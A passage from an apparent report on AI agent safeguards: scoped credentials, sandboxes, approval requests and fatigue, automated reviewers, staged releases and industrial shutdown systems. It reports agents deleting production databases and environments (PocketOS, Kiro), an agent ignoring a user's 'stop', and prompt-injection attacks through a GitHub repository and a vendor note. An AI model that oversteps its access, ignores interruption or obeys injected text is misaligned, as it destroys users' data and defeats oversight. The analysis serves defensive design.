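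They also disagree about backups. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's claim that usable copies existed. But Crane had no way to restore them and no answer about them for more than a day, so they were of little use to the rental firms that weekend.

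Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and leaves none on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so the post overstates the server's protection when it claims that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue".

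Several changes might have helped:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway refuses the request, and PocketOS loses nothing |
| A token that worked only in the test environment | Railway refuses to delete a production volume, but Crane can't use the token for the live site's domains |
| The 48-hour delay in the API | The service goes down, and PocketOS restores the volume that day |
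| A recent backup under separate credentials | PocketOS loses only the data added since the backup |
| Stronger instructions to the agent | Uncertain |

The first change alone would have been enough, even if the agent had made the same mistake and found the same file. But PocketOS may not have been able to make it. A project token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to production, and nothing in Railway's description suggests that such a token would be blocked from deleting a volume. The 48-hour delay is the best alternative because it works with any token, and Crane noticed the deletion when almost all of the 48 hours would have remained.

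### Limits outside the credential

Limiting an agent's credentials doesn't restrict its access to systems that don't require them. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without an account or password, so narrower tokens would not have kept it out, but a rule blocking its connection to the portal would have.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes five nested limits, from innermost to outermost: a sandbox around the program, isolation of its files, network restrictions, limits on how often it can call a service, and a spending cap.

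**Sandboxes and file limits** restrict what a program, whether the agent or a tool server, can run and read on its own machine. MCP's security guidance recommends starting a tool server on the user's machine with minimal access to files and the network, because it runs with the same privileges as the agent's software. At PocketOS, a sandbox limited to the files needed for the job could have hidden the token, if the token's file wasn't one of them.

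**Network rules** restrict where the program can connect. The safest kind lists the permitted destinations and blocks everything else. Internal addresses need particular care because cloud servers often have a fixed internal address from which programs can fetch credentials. An agent that can reach it may gain permissions nobody meant to give it. Operators can block such addresses by sending all outgoing traffic through a separate program called an egress proxy. Checking a web address once isn't enough, because an attacker can point its domain name to a harmless server during the check and to an internal system a moment later.

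**Rate limits and budgets** restrict quantity, and they do different jobs. Suppose an agent can start ten test servers at the beginning of each hour, and each server costs $2 an hour to run. The agent never exceeds its rate limit, but the servers keep running, so the bill is $20 for the first hour, $40 for the second, and so on. After a day it totals

$$\$20 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 24) = \$6{,}000.$$

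A $100 budget would run out during the third hour. At that point the system has to block new servers and also shut down the 30 already running, which would otherwise go on costing $60 an hour.

Nesting limits helps only if the agent can't change the outer ones from inside. A spending cap won't stop an agent that has a token to raise it, and neither will a network rule if the agent can edit the firewall. The limits also shouldn't share a weakness. If one administrator password controls the sandbox, the firewall and the budget, an agent that finds the password can escape all three.

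### Where scoping falls short

**Coarse permissions.** An organisation can't issue a narrower credential than the service supports. If an email provider offers only "read mail" and "send mail", no token can restrict an agent to emailing existing customers. The organisation can instead put its own program between the agent and the service, which holds the broad token and forwards only messages that meet the organisation's rules. This is how He and Yu's system for infrastructure changes works. It limits what the agent can do, but the program becomes a valuable target for attackers because it holds the broad token.

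**Stray credentials.** PocketOS's domain token and the web shop's copied password both gave an agent access that nobody had intended. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, so the agent never has a password to leave in a file. A vault doesn't remove passwords that people have already left elsewhere, and those often grant far more access than anyone uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. An organisation therefore has to find and cancel old credentials before it can rely on the new ones.

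Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one agent has them all. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which someone put malicious instructions in a public GitHub repository. An agent read them, then read its user's private repositories and published the contents. The agent needed only ordinary permissions to read public text, read private files and publish.

They would forbid a session from combining them, and would count a permission as used even after it expires, because the agent may still remember what it read. As a session approaches a forbidden combination, the price of further permissions rises. If $\phi$ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the price is multiplied by

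$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}.$$

With one of three permissions the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

Rules like this also block useful work. Noyan tested bans on dangerous combinations with the task-reading model switched off. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. A rule for a single agent can also miss a combination spread across several agents. If one agent reads private files and passes a summary to another that can publish, neither breaks the rule. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this problem.

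**Borrowed authority.** Suppose the web shop has a support agent that can read every customer's orders, and one customer persuades it to reveal another's address. The order service grants the request because the agent has the right permission. Security engineers call the agent a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its rights for someone else. Token exchange is a good remedy. If the agent has to exchange the customer's own token for one that covers only that customer's orders, the order service will refuse requests for anyone else's.

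Tool servers can be confused deputies too. MCP's security guidance describes a tool server that uses one identity at an outside service for everyone who connects through it. When a user first approves the connection, the outside service records the approval. An attacker then registers a separate program with the tool server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service skips the approval step because of the earlier approval, and the attacker's program gains access to the user's account. MCP therefore requires such tool servers to get the user's consent for each program separately.

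Neither remedy would have stopped the GitHub attack, because the agent was acting for the right user with that user's token. The service could not detect that the instruction came from someone else. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent tries to delete a production database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and its scope covers deletion, so the request goes through. MCP has no standard way for the tool server to hold the request until the user confirms it.

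## When a person must approve

In WorkOS's example, the database would survive if the tool server held the deletion until someone confirmed it. A person can supervise an agent by approving each action, approving a plan, approving only actions outside set limits, or watching and interrupting.

### Four ways to involve a person

An agent that needs approval for each action stops before every step that changes something and shows its user the request. The user can then catch mistakes that are visible in the request, such as a payment to the wrong account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that the request doesn't reveal. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called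 report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the only sign of trouble is several steps earlier.

Approving a plan lets the user see how the steps fit together and correct a misunderstanding before it does damage. In Claude Code's plan mode, described in Anthropic's *permission modes*, the agent normally can't edit the project until the user accepts its plan. The later actions still need a check, because a plan that is sound overall can get a detail wrong, such as which of two databases to clear, and the agent may depart from the plan after reading hostile instructions. When Claude Code users accept a plan, they choose whether to check the edits themselves or leave that to an automated reviewer.

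OpenAI's Codex usually asks for approval only when it needs to go outside its sandbox, which makes its user an approver as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the term. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have needed approval. A user who reviews only requests to leave the sandbox can't stop the agent from doing damage inside it.

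Someone who monitors an agent can notice patterns that no single request reveals, such as the same fix failing repeatedly. Monitoring fails when the agent acts too fast for the person to interrupt, or when it ignores the interruption. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A dependable stop control ends the program or revokes its credentials, because typing "stop" only gives the model another instruction, which it may ignore.

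### How much supervision agents get

Anthropic's February 2026 study offers some evidence on what people do in practice. It combined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from Anthropic's public API with data from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. Claude classified the tool calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand.

| Measure | Result |
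|---|---|
| API calls from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| API calls with a person apparently involved | 73% |
| API calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| Human involvement in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code | 87% of calls |
| Human involvement in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler | 67% of calls |
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval, from new to experienced users | About 20% to over 40% |
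| Claude Code turns that users interrupted, from new to experienced users | 5% to about 9% |

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The totals also don't show how the categories overlap, so all of the irreversible calls (0.8%, or about 8,000) could be among the 27% with no apparent human involvement.

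Anthropic also grouped similar calls and plotted each group's average risk against its average autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. Calls that planted backdoors to steal API keys averaged 6.0 out of 10 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests. Calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

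The scarcity of high-risk, high-autonomy groups is weak evidence that people match autonomy to risk. Most calls were low-risk, so there would have been few such groups even if people had ignored risk. Also, the autonomy score measures how independently the agent seemed to be operating, as opposed to following explicit instructions. Retrieving a patient's records may have scored low only because a user asked for them, not because anyone checked the request.

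Human involvement fell from 87% on simpler tasks to 67% on harder ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that oversight was poorly matched to risk, because complexity and risk are different things. Writing a compiler is complex but fairly safe, while deleting a database is dangerous and takes one line. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

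The data come from one company's models, count long coding tasks many times over, and leave out any review after the call. They also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default in Claude Code. During the study, Claude Code asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The new default encourages it to keep working without asking, so these questions may now provide less supervision.

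### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the rate was 97% in Anthropic's August figures. High approval rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests they do push back on some requests, although people can reject a plan as a matter of taste.

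The falling catch rate in the experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence. Some of the fall may come from differences between the testers, though, because people who click quickly get through more requests.

People also avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding agent users, in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kind of action without a close look.

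Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests of this kind in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agents. They warn that the usual way to avoid these requests, an "always allow" button, steadily expands an agent's permissions without ever reducing them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

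Yan's experiment suggests that asking for approval less often isn't a sufficient remedy. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Approval of requests that went too far |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
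| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict approval fatigue. But it is evidence against the idea that people examine requests carefully just because there are fewer of them. Participants also decided little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

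### How coding agents sort actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a common way to arrange an approval gate. Software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Because the software checks the forbidden list first, a careless "allow" rule can't override a ban. Coding agents increasingly send the remaining actions to a second AI model.

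| | Runs without review | Goes to the automated reviewer | What the reviewer should normally block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Reading files, most edits inside the project | Most other actions, including shell commands that change something | Production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage, overwriting shared code history |
| Codex with Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox | Requests to go outside it | Sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, seriously destructive actions |

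Which actions need a person's approval is a matter of judgement, and developers change their rules over time. In March, Claude Code's default rules blocked an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but the current rules allow it.

Codex has separate settings for agency and autonomy, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the sandbox mode and the approval policy. An administrator can keep the sandbox tight and still choose whether a person or Auto-review handles requests to leave it. In OpenAI's own setup, described in *running codex safely*, Codex can reach expected network destinations, is blocked from unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

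The two reviewers receive different information. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway it, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. But it may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the number of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) notes that Codex's reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can look things up for itself. This should help it identify what a deletion would remove, but it also gives an attacker a way to get text in front of the reviewer.

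A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do the task. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review rejected 7 of the 720 requests. Codex found an alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Users can also clear many of Claude Code's blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. Before the agent can overwrite a branch's history, for example, the user has to permit the force-push and name the branch.

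### Error rates of automated reviewers

The makers' latest published figures come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer.

| Reviewer and date | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks devised with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% |
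| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections that ran code, leaked secrets or uploaded data | 0.7% |

The reviewers seldom block acceptable actions. Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls in March, and Codex's rejected 0.9% of requests that users had approved. The last row of the table excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. With those included, Codex's reviewer missed 9.8% of the injections, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor.

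The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent would take this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic describes the missing step as checking for "consent for the blast radius of the action".

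Vague instructions make this much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave an early version of auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, or 81%. This stress test of an older version doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary work. Still, "restart the payment service on the test server" is a far safer instruction than "restart the service".

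### Approval and blame

Critics of routine approval argue that it protects the company more than the user. If something goes wrong, the company has a record that a person agreed, but that person had a few seconds to decide, saw a command instead of its effects, and may have answered a hundred similar requests that day.

Yan's results support this. In the group that set its own rules, 148 of the actions that went too far took effect, and users had approved 133 of them. Anyone reading a log would attribute those 133 to the users, yet the users reported high control over the assistant. Some of the approvals may have been sincere, since all 31 people agreed when the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, and the call could do little harm. But nearly half of those asked also let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

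The usual reply is that approvals can work when they are rare and the approver is well informed. The evidence is better for information than for rarity. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with four versions of the request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
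| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no further gain. Real approvers would probably do worse, because half of these requests were unsafe, whereas someone who has seen a thousand harmless requests has little reason to expect an unsafe one.

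Keeping human approvals rare matters mainly because careful review takes time. At 33.2 seconds each, reviewing all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take about 6.6 hours, while reviewing only the three that reached a person would take under two minutes. But the person never sees a dangerous request that Auto-review has wrongly approved.

Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. A second approver could help, and Amazon reportedly requires senior sign-off for some software changes. If two reviewers erred independently at that rate, both would approve only about 6% of unsafe requests. However, two people reading the same misleading request tend to make the same mistake.

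The objection therefore seems right about routine requests to approve single commands, but not about approval in general. A company that relies on approvers could test whether they catch dangerous requests by occasionally inserting a harmless fake that looks dangerous and counting how many people refuse it. If hardly anyone does, it would be unfair to blame the next person who approves a dangerous request.

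### What a request should show

An approver needs to know what the action will change, what else it could affect, and how to undo it. For the web shop's release, the difference might look like this:

| | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Run deploy.sh | Release version 212 of the checkout code to the live shop |
| Reach | Not shown | Every customer who checks out, and about $4,000 of sales an hour |
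| Way back | Not shown | Restore version 211, which takes about ten minutes, and refund anyone overcharged meanwhile |

Hossain and colleagues add that the request should quote the user's original restriction so that the approver doesn't have to remember it. In the invoice case, their request shows the restriction, "summary totals only", above a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The approver can open the log entries that support this statement. If the details of the action change after approval, the system checks the action again.

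The facts in an approval request should come from the systems involved, not the agent, because a confused agent will describe its mistake as if it were correct, and a hijacked one may lie. Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. The violations it missed are a problem for any approval request, since a clear, well-organised summary that omits the danger could make an approver more confident in a bad decision. When evidence is missing, the monitor marks the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

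The PocketOS deletion shows why it matters where the facts in an approval request come from. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, so a request it wrote would probably have repeated the error. Railway's systems could have identified the volume as production storage and warned that its attached backups would also be deleted.

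## Software releases and infrastructure

An engineer who approves version 212 of the checkout code relies partly on being able to restore version 211 in about ten minutes. Release engineering, the work of getting changed software safely to users, provides this ability and several other limits on damage. Engineers developed these limits because people also write faulty code, so most of the limits work the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change.

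### Releasing to a few users first

A careful release usually goes through these steps:

1. Automated tests run on the changed code, and a failure stops the release.
2. The new version runs in a test environment with no access to live data.
3. A small share of users, perhaps 1%, gets the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.
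4. Software compares errors, speed and completed sales in the two groups.
5. If the new version does worse, the software sends its users back to the old one. Otherwise it raises the share in stages until everyone has the new version.

The tests are the weakest of these limits on the web shop's agent because its token for the code repository lets it edit the tests as well as the code. It can't weaken the later steps this way unless it can also change the release software.

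To see how much a canary release can help, suppose a service has one million users and a fault stops them from using it. Multiplying the number of users by the minutes they lose gives the damage in user-minutes:

| Release | Calculation | User-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for ten minutes | 10,000 × 10 | 100,000 |
| All users for an hour | 1,000,000 × 60 | 60,000,000 |

The staged release does 600 times less damage because it reaches 100 times fewer users and stops in a sixth of the time.

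That figure only applies to faults that show up in the first ten minutes. Suppose the canary stage catches 90% of faults, and the rest go on to affect everyone for an hour. The average loss per fault is then

$$0.9 \times 100{,}000 + 0.1 \times 60{,}100{,}000 = 6{,}100{,}000,$$

which is only about ten times better than releasing to everyone at once. Starting with 0.1% of users instead of 1% would barely change this, but catching 99% of faults would bring the average down to 700,000. So once a company has a canary stage, it will usually gain more from better detection than from a smaller first group.

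Small companies have a harder time with this. If the web shop's average order is $50, its $4,000 an hour comes from 80 orders, and 1% of its customers would place about 0.13 orders in ten minutes, so the shop would learn almost nothing. Sending half its customers to the new version for 30 minutes would produce about 20 orders, but it would also expose $1,000 of sales to the fault. The shop also has to monitor the right thing. A checkout that charges for delivery twice still completes its sales and reports no errors, so the shop would need to compare each charge with the advertised price.

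Staged release also protects better against accidents than against attacks. A hijacked agent could write code that behaves normally until a date after the release is complete.

### Isolated cells and shared systems

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users, such as 1%, but it doesn't limit what that version can damage. If those users share a database with everyone else, a faulty deletion can remove anyone's records.

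The cells that AWS uses protect better here. If a service divides its customers among 20 cells, each with its own servers and database, a bad release to one cell can reach only about 5% of customers, even if it destroys the cell's data. But cells cost more to run and usually still share a few things, such as the system that directs each customer to the right cell.

Shared systems like that can have an enormous blast radius. In October 2025, a disruption at DynamoDB, an AWS database service, spread to other parts of AWS. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) traces the disruption to a race condition in the automation that managed DNS, the system computers use to look up one another's addresses. A race condition is a fault that depends on the order in which processes happen to run, and this one erased the service's address for a whole region. Hall emphasises that AI had not written the automation's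 code. A rule requiring extra review for AI-written code would therefore have missed the defect, while a rule covering anything that can erase a shared address might have caught it.

Automatic rollback restores the old code but not the data that the new code changed. The old code may not even run if the release also changed the database's structure. Engineers often avoid this problem by splitting the change into stages. To replace a column in a table, they add the new column, have the software write to both for a while, and delete the old column only when they are confident in the new version. Every stage except the deletion is then easy to reverse.

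### Sorting a coding agent's actions

With these protections in place, a company can give its coding agent more freedom for some actions than for others. The defaults below apply the argument from consequence to six common actions. They aren't a published standard, and each has exceptions.

| Action | Reasonable default | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code in a separate copy | Act alone | The file controls the tests or the release process |
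| Merging the edit into the shared code | Act alone once the tests pass | Merging automatically starts a production release |
| Deploying | Act alone in the test environment, ask first in production | A small fix with a canary stage and automatic rollback |
| Changing a database's structure | Ask first | Adding an empty column, which is easy to reverse |
| Altering access rights | Ask first to remove a right, no ability to grant one | Removing a right that engineers need during an outage |
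| Deleting an environment | No access in production | A temporary environment that the agent created itself |

Merging code is hard to classify by blast radius because its consequences depend on what each company has set it to trigger. A merge might only put code where colleagues can see and discard it, or it might start a release to every customer. A coding agent's maker can't know which applies at a given company, so any general default for merging will be wrong for some companies.

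Staged release makes the most difference in production deployments. A canary stage and automatic rollback may reduce the possible loss below the break-even point for review. The agent could then release small fixes without human review, provided they don't write to shared data in a new way. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary similarly requires no human signature to restore an earlier release.

Access rights deserve stricter treatment than their immediate effects suggest. Granting a permission expands what the agent can do next, so every other row of the table may become inaccurate. This is true even though the grant damages nothing by itself and someone can revoke it in seconds.

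Deleting an environment is dangerous partly because agents mix environments up. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for the test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. The PocketOS agent made much the same mistake. An agent allowed to delete only test environments therefore needs a credential that fails in production. Even then, it may delete the only copy of a file if someone stored it in an environment labelled "test".

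Companies outside the software industry also have this problem. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a show's production server and wiped the finished season and months of work.

### The Kiro interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times linked a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to the technology news site GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called this outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable".

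Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to user error in the form of a "misconfigured role", meaning someone had set up the wrong permissions. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

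These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The Financial Times and Amazon agree that the interruption happened, and Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change. The original Financial Times story also included Amazon's position that this was user error.

The blast radius was small in most respects, since the outage affected one cost-tracking tool in mainland China. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* greatly overstates it by saying that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours". Quinn (2026), who writes a newsletter about AWS, reasonably argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that "one of 39 regions" understates the failure for customers there, because the tool went down for an entire partition (a separately run part of AWS).

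The worrying part is the thirteen-hour duration, which is 78 times as long as the ten minutes in the canary example. A likely reason is that engineers can quickly go back to an old version only while it still exists, and an agent that deletes an environment deletes that version too.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. On 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss the outages.

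Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a republished Financial Times story, quotes a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It listed new uses of generative AI that lacked established safeguards as a contributing factor. The reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

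The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a second public rebuttal, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the sign-off rule as fact.

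There is better evidence for a different rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect retail customers. NDTV reported it, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents. Engineers changing those systems would have to get two reviewers, document the change in an approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called this "controlled friction". The reset may also be consistent with Amazon's denial, since it applies to everyone who works on critical systems, not specifically to engineers who use AI.

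The same documents give figures for two of the outages:

| Date | Reported cause | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Partly Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q | About 120,000 |
| 5 March | A production change that skipped the formal approval process | 6.3 million |

The second outage lost more than 50 times as many orders, and the documents, as NDTV describes them, don't attribute it to AI. If these figures are right, a sign-off rule triggered by AI assistance would have targeted the smaller problem. The rule for 335 critical systems is better designed because it depends on what a change could break and applies even when nobody knows or admits how much of the code came from an AI.

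It still depends on reviewers paying attention. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported in June that Amazon's top security engineer considers human review unreliable when it is repetitive because people "are not terribly consistent". That fits the evidence on approval fatigue and is a reason to keep the list of critical systems short. Treadwell said the company would also invest in longer-lasting automated safeguards.

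### User error and too much autonomy

"User error" and "too much autonomy" are compatible explanations of the Kiro interruption because they mostly describe different conditions that contributed to it. Kiro's role permitted it to delete a production environment, which is a matter of agency. If the Financial Times's sources are right, nobody had to approve the deletion, which is a matter of autonomy. Kiro also chose to delete the environment as a way to fix the problem. Changing any one of these three conditions would probably have prevented the interruption.

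In its explanation, Amazon focuses on the permissions, but the safeguards it added include mandatory peer review for production access. Reviewing which permissions someone gets would correct the error Amazon described, while reviewing what they are about to do in production would also reduce autonomy.

The explanations imply different fixes. If the misconfigured role was the only cause, Amazon can correct its roles and let its agents keep working alone. If Kiro's judgement was part of the problem, correct roles won't be enough, because an agent that has good reason to delete some environments will sometimes delete the wrong one. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew that human operators understand what they should and shouldn't do when they act, whereas an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to". On this view, a person with the same excessive permissions might have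 hesitated.

Holger Mueller of Constellation Research replied in the same article that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". This is a reasonable standard, but neither Amazon's statements nor the reports about Kiro compare the error rates of AI and human code. The standard also leaves out volume. Suppose engineers release 1,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage. If agents help them release 5,000 changes at the same error rate, the company goes from one outage a month to five. To keep total disruption from rising, it would have to cut the error rate to one in 5,000 or make each outage smaller.

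Incentives affect that volume. Quinn criticises Amazon for pressing its teams to adopt AI tools while laying off the people who would review the output. In November, Amazon revised its software engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much engineers use AI, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

In the wiki incident, the AI tool only gave advice and an engineer decided to act on it. That is Level 0 on Reavis's scale, so too much autonomy is a poor explanation for what happened. Amazon's account points to blast radius, saying its systems let the engineer's error have "broader impact than it should have". Quinn reads the incident the same way and says one person's bad information spread too far because there weren't enough safeguards. An AI system with no autonomy can still contribute to a major outage if the person it advises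 has enough access.

### Power, water and industrial plants

Rollback works because software is easy to copy and restore. But a pump that runs dry may need replacing, and nobody can take back untreated sewage once it reaches a river. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment, and includes the controllers in power stations, water works and factories.

The main government guidance on AI in these systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published that December. It is voluntary, and it predates the Five Eyes guidance on agents by about five months. It describes typical uses of AI at different layers of a plant:

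| Layer | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 and 3 | Systems that supervise a process or a site | Predictive models that warn of faults, forecast maintenance and advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on data exported from the plant |

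AI already helps control equipment, but the models used for this are usually trained for a single task. Language models and agents are used mostly for office work.

The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT environments, because these models can produce plausible but false information. It is less strict about other decisions, advising operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. One reason is that a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. Another is that an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment that needs a correction within a fixed time.

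It also recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system, rather than giving the AI system a permanent connection into the plant. An agent that receives hourly copies of pressure readings can analyse them but has no way to open a valve.

Operators can also adopt a version of staged release. The guidance recommends testing first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant, where a water company might start with one pump. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a fault in one pump can damage the pipes it shares with the others.

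### Independent shutdown systems

Industrial plants limited the damage from bad controllers long before AI agents existed. A separate safety system, with its own sensors and its own means of stopping the process, shuts the equipment down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. In a chemical plant, the ordinary controller might keep a tank's pressure between 5 and 8 bar, while the safety system cuts off the supply at 10 bar, regardless of why the pressure rose.

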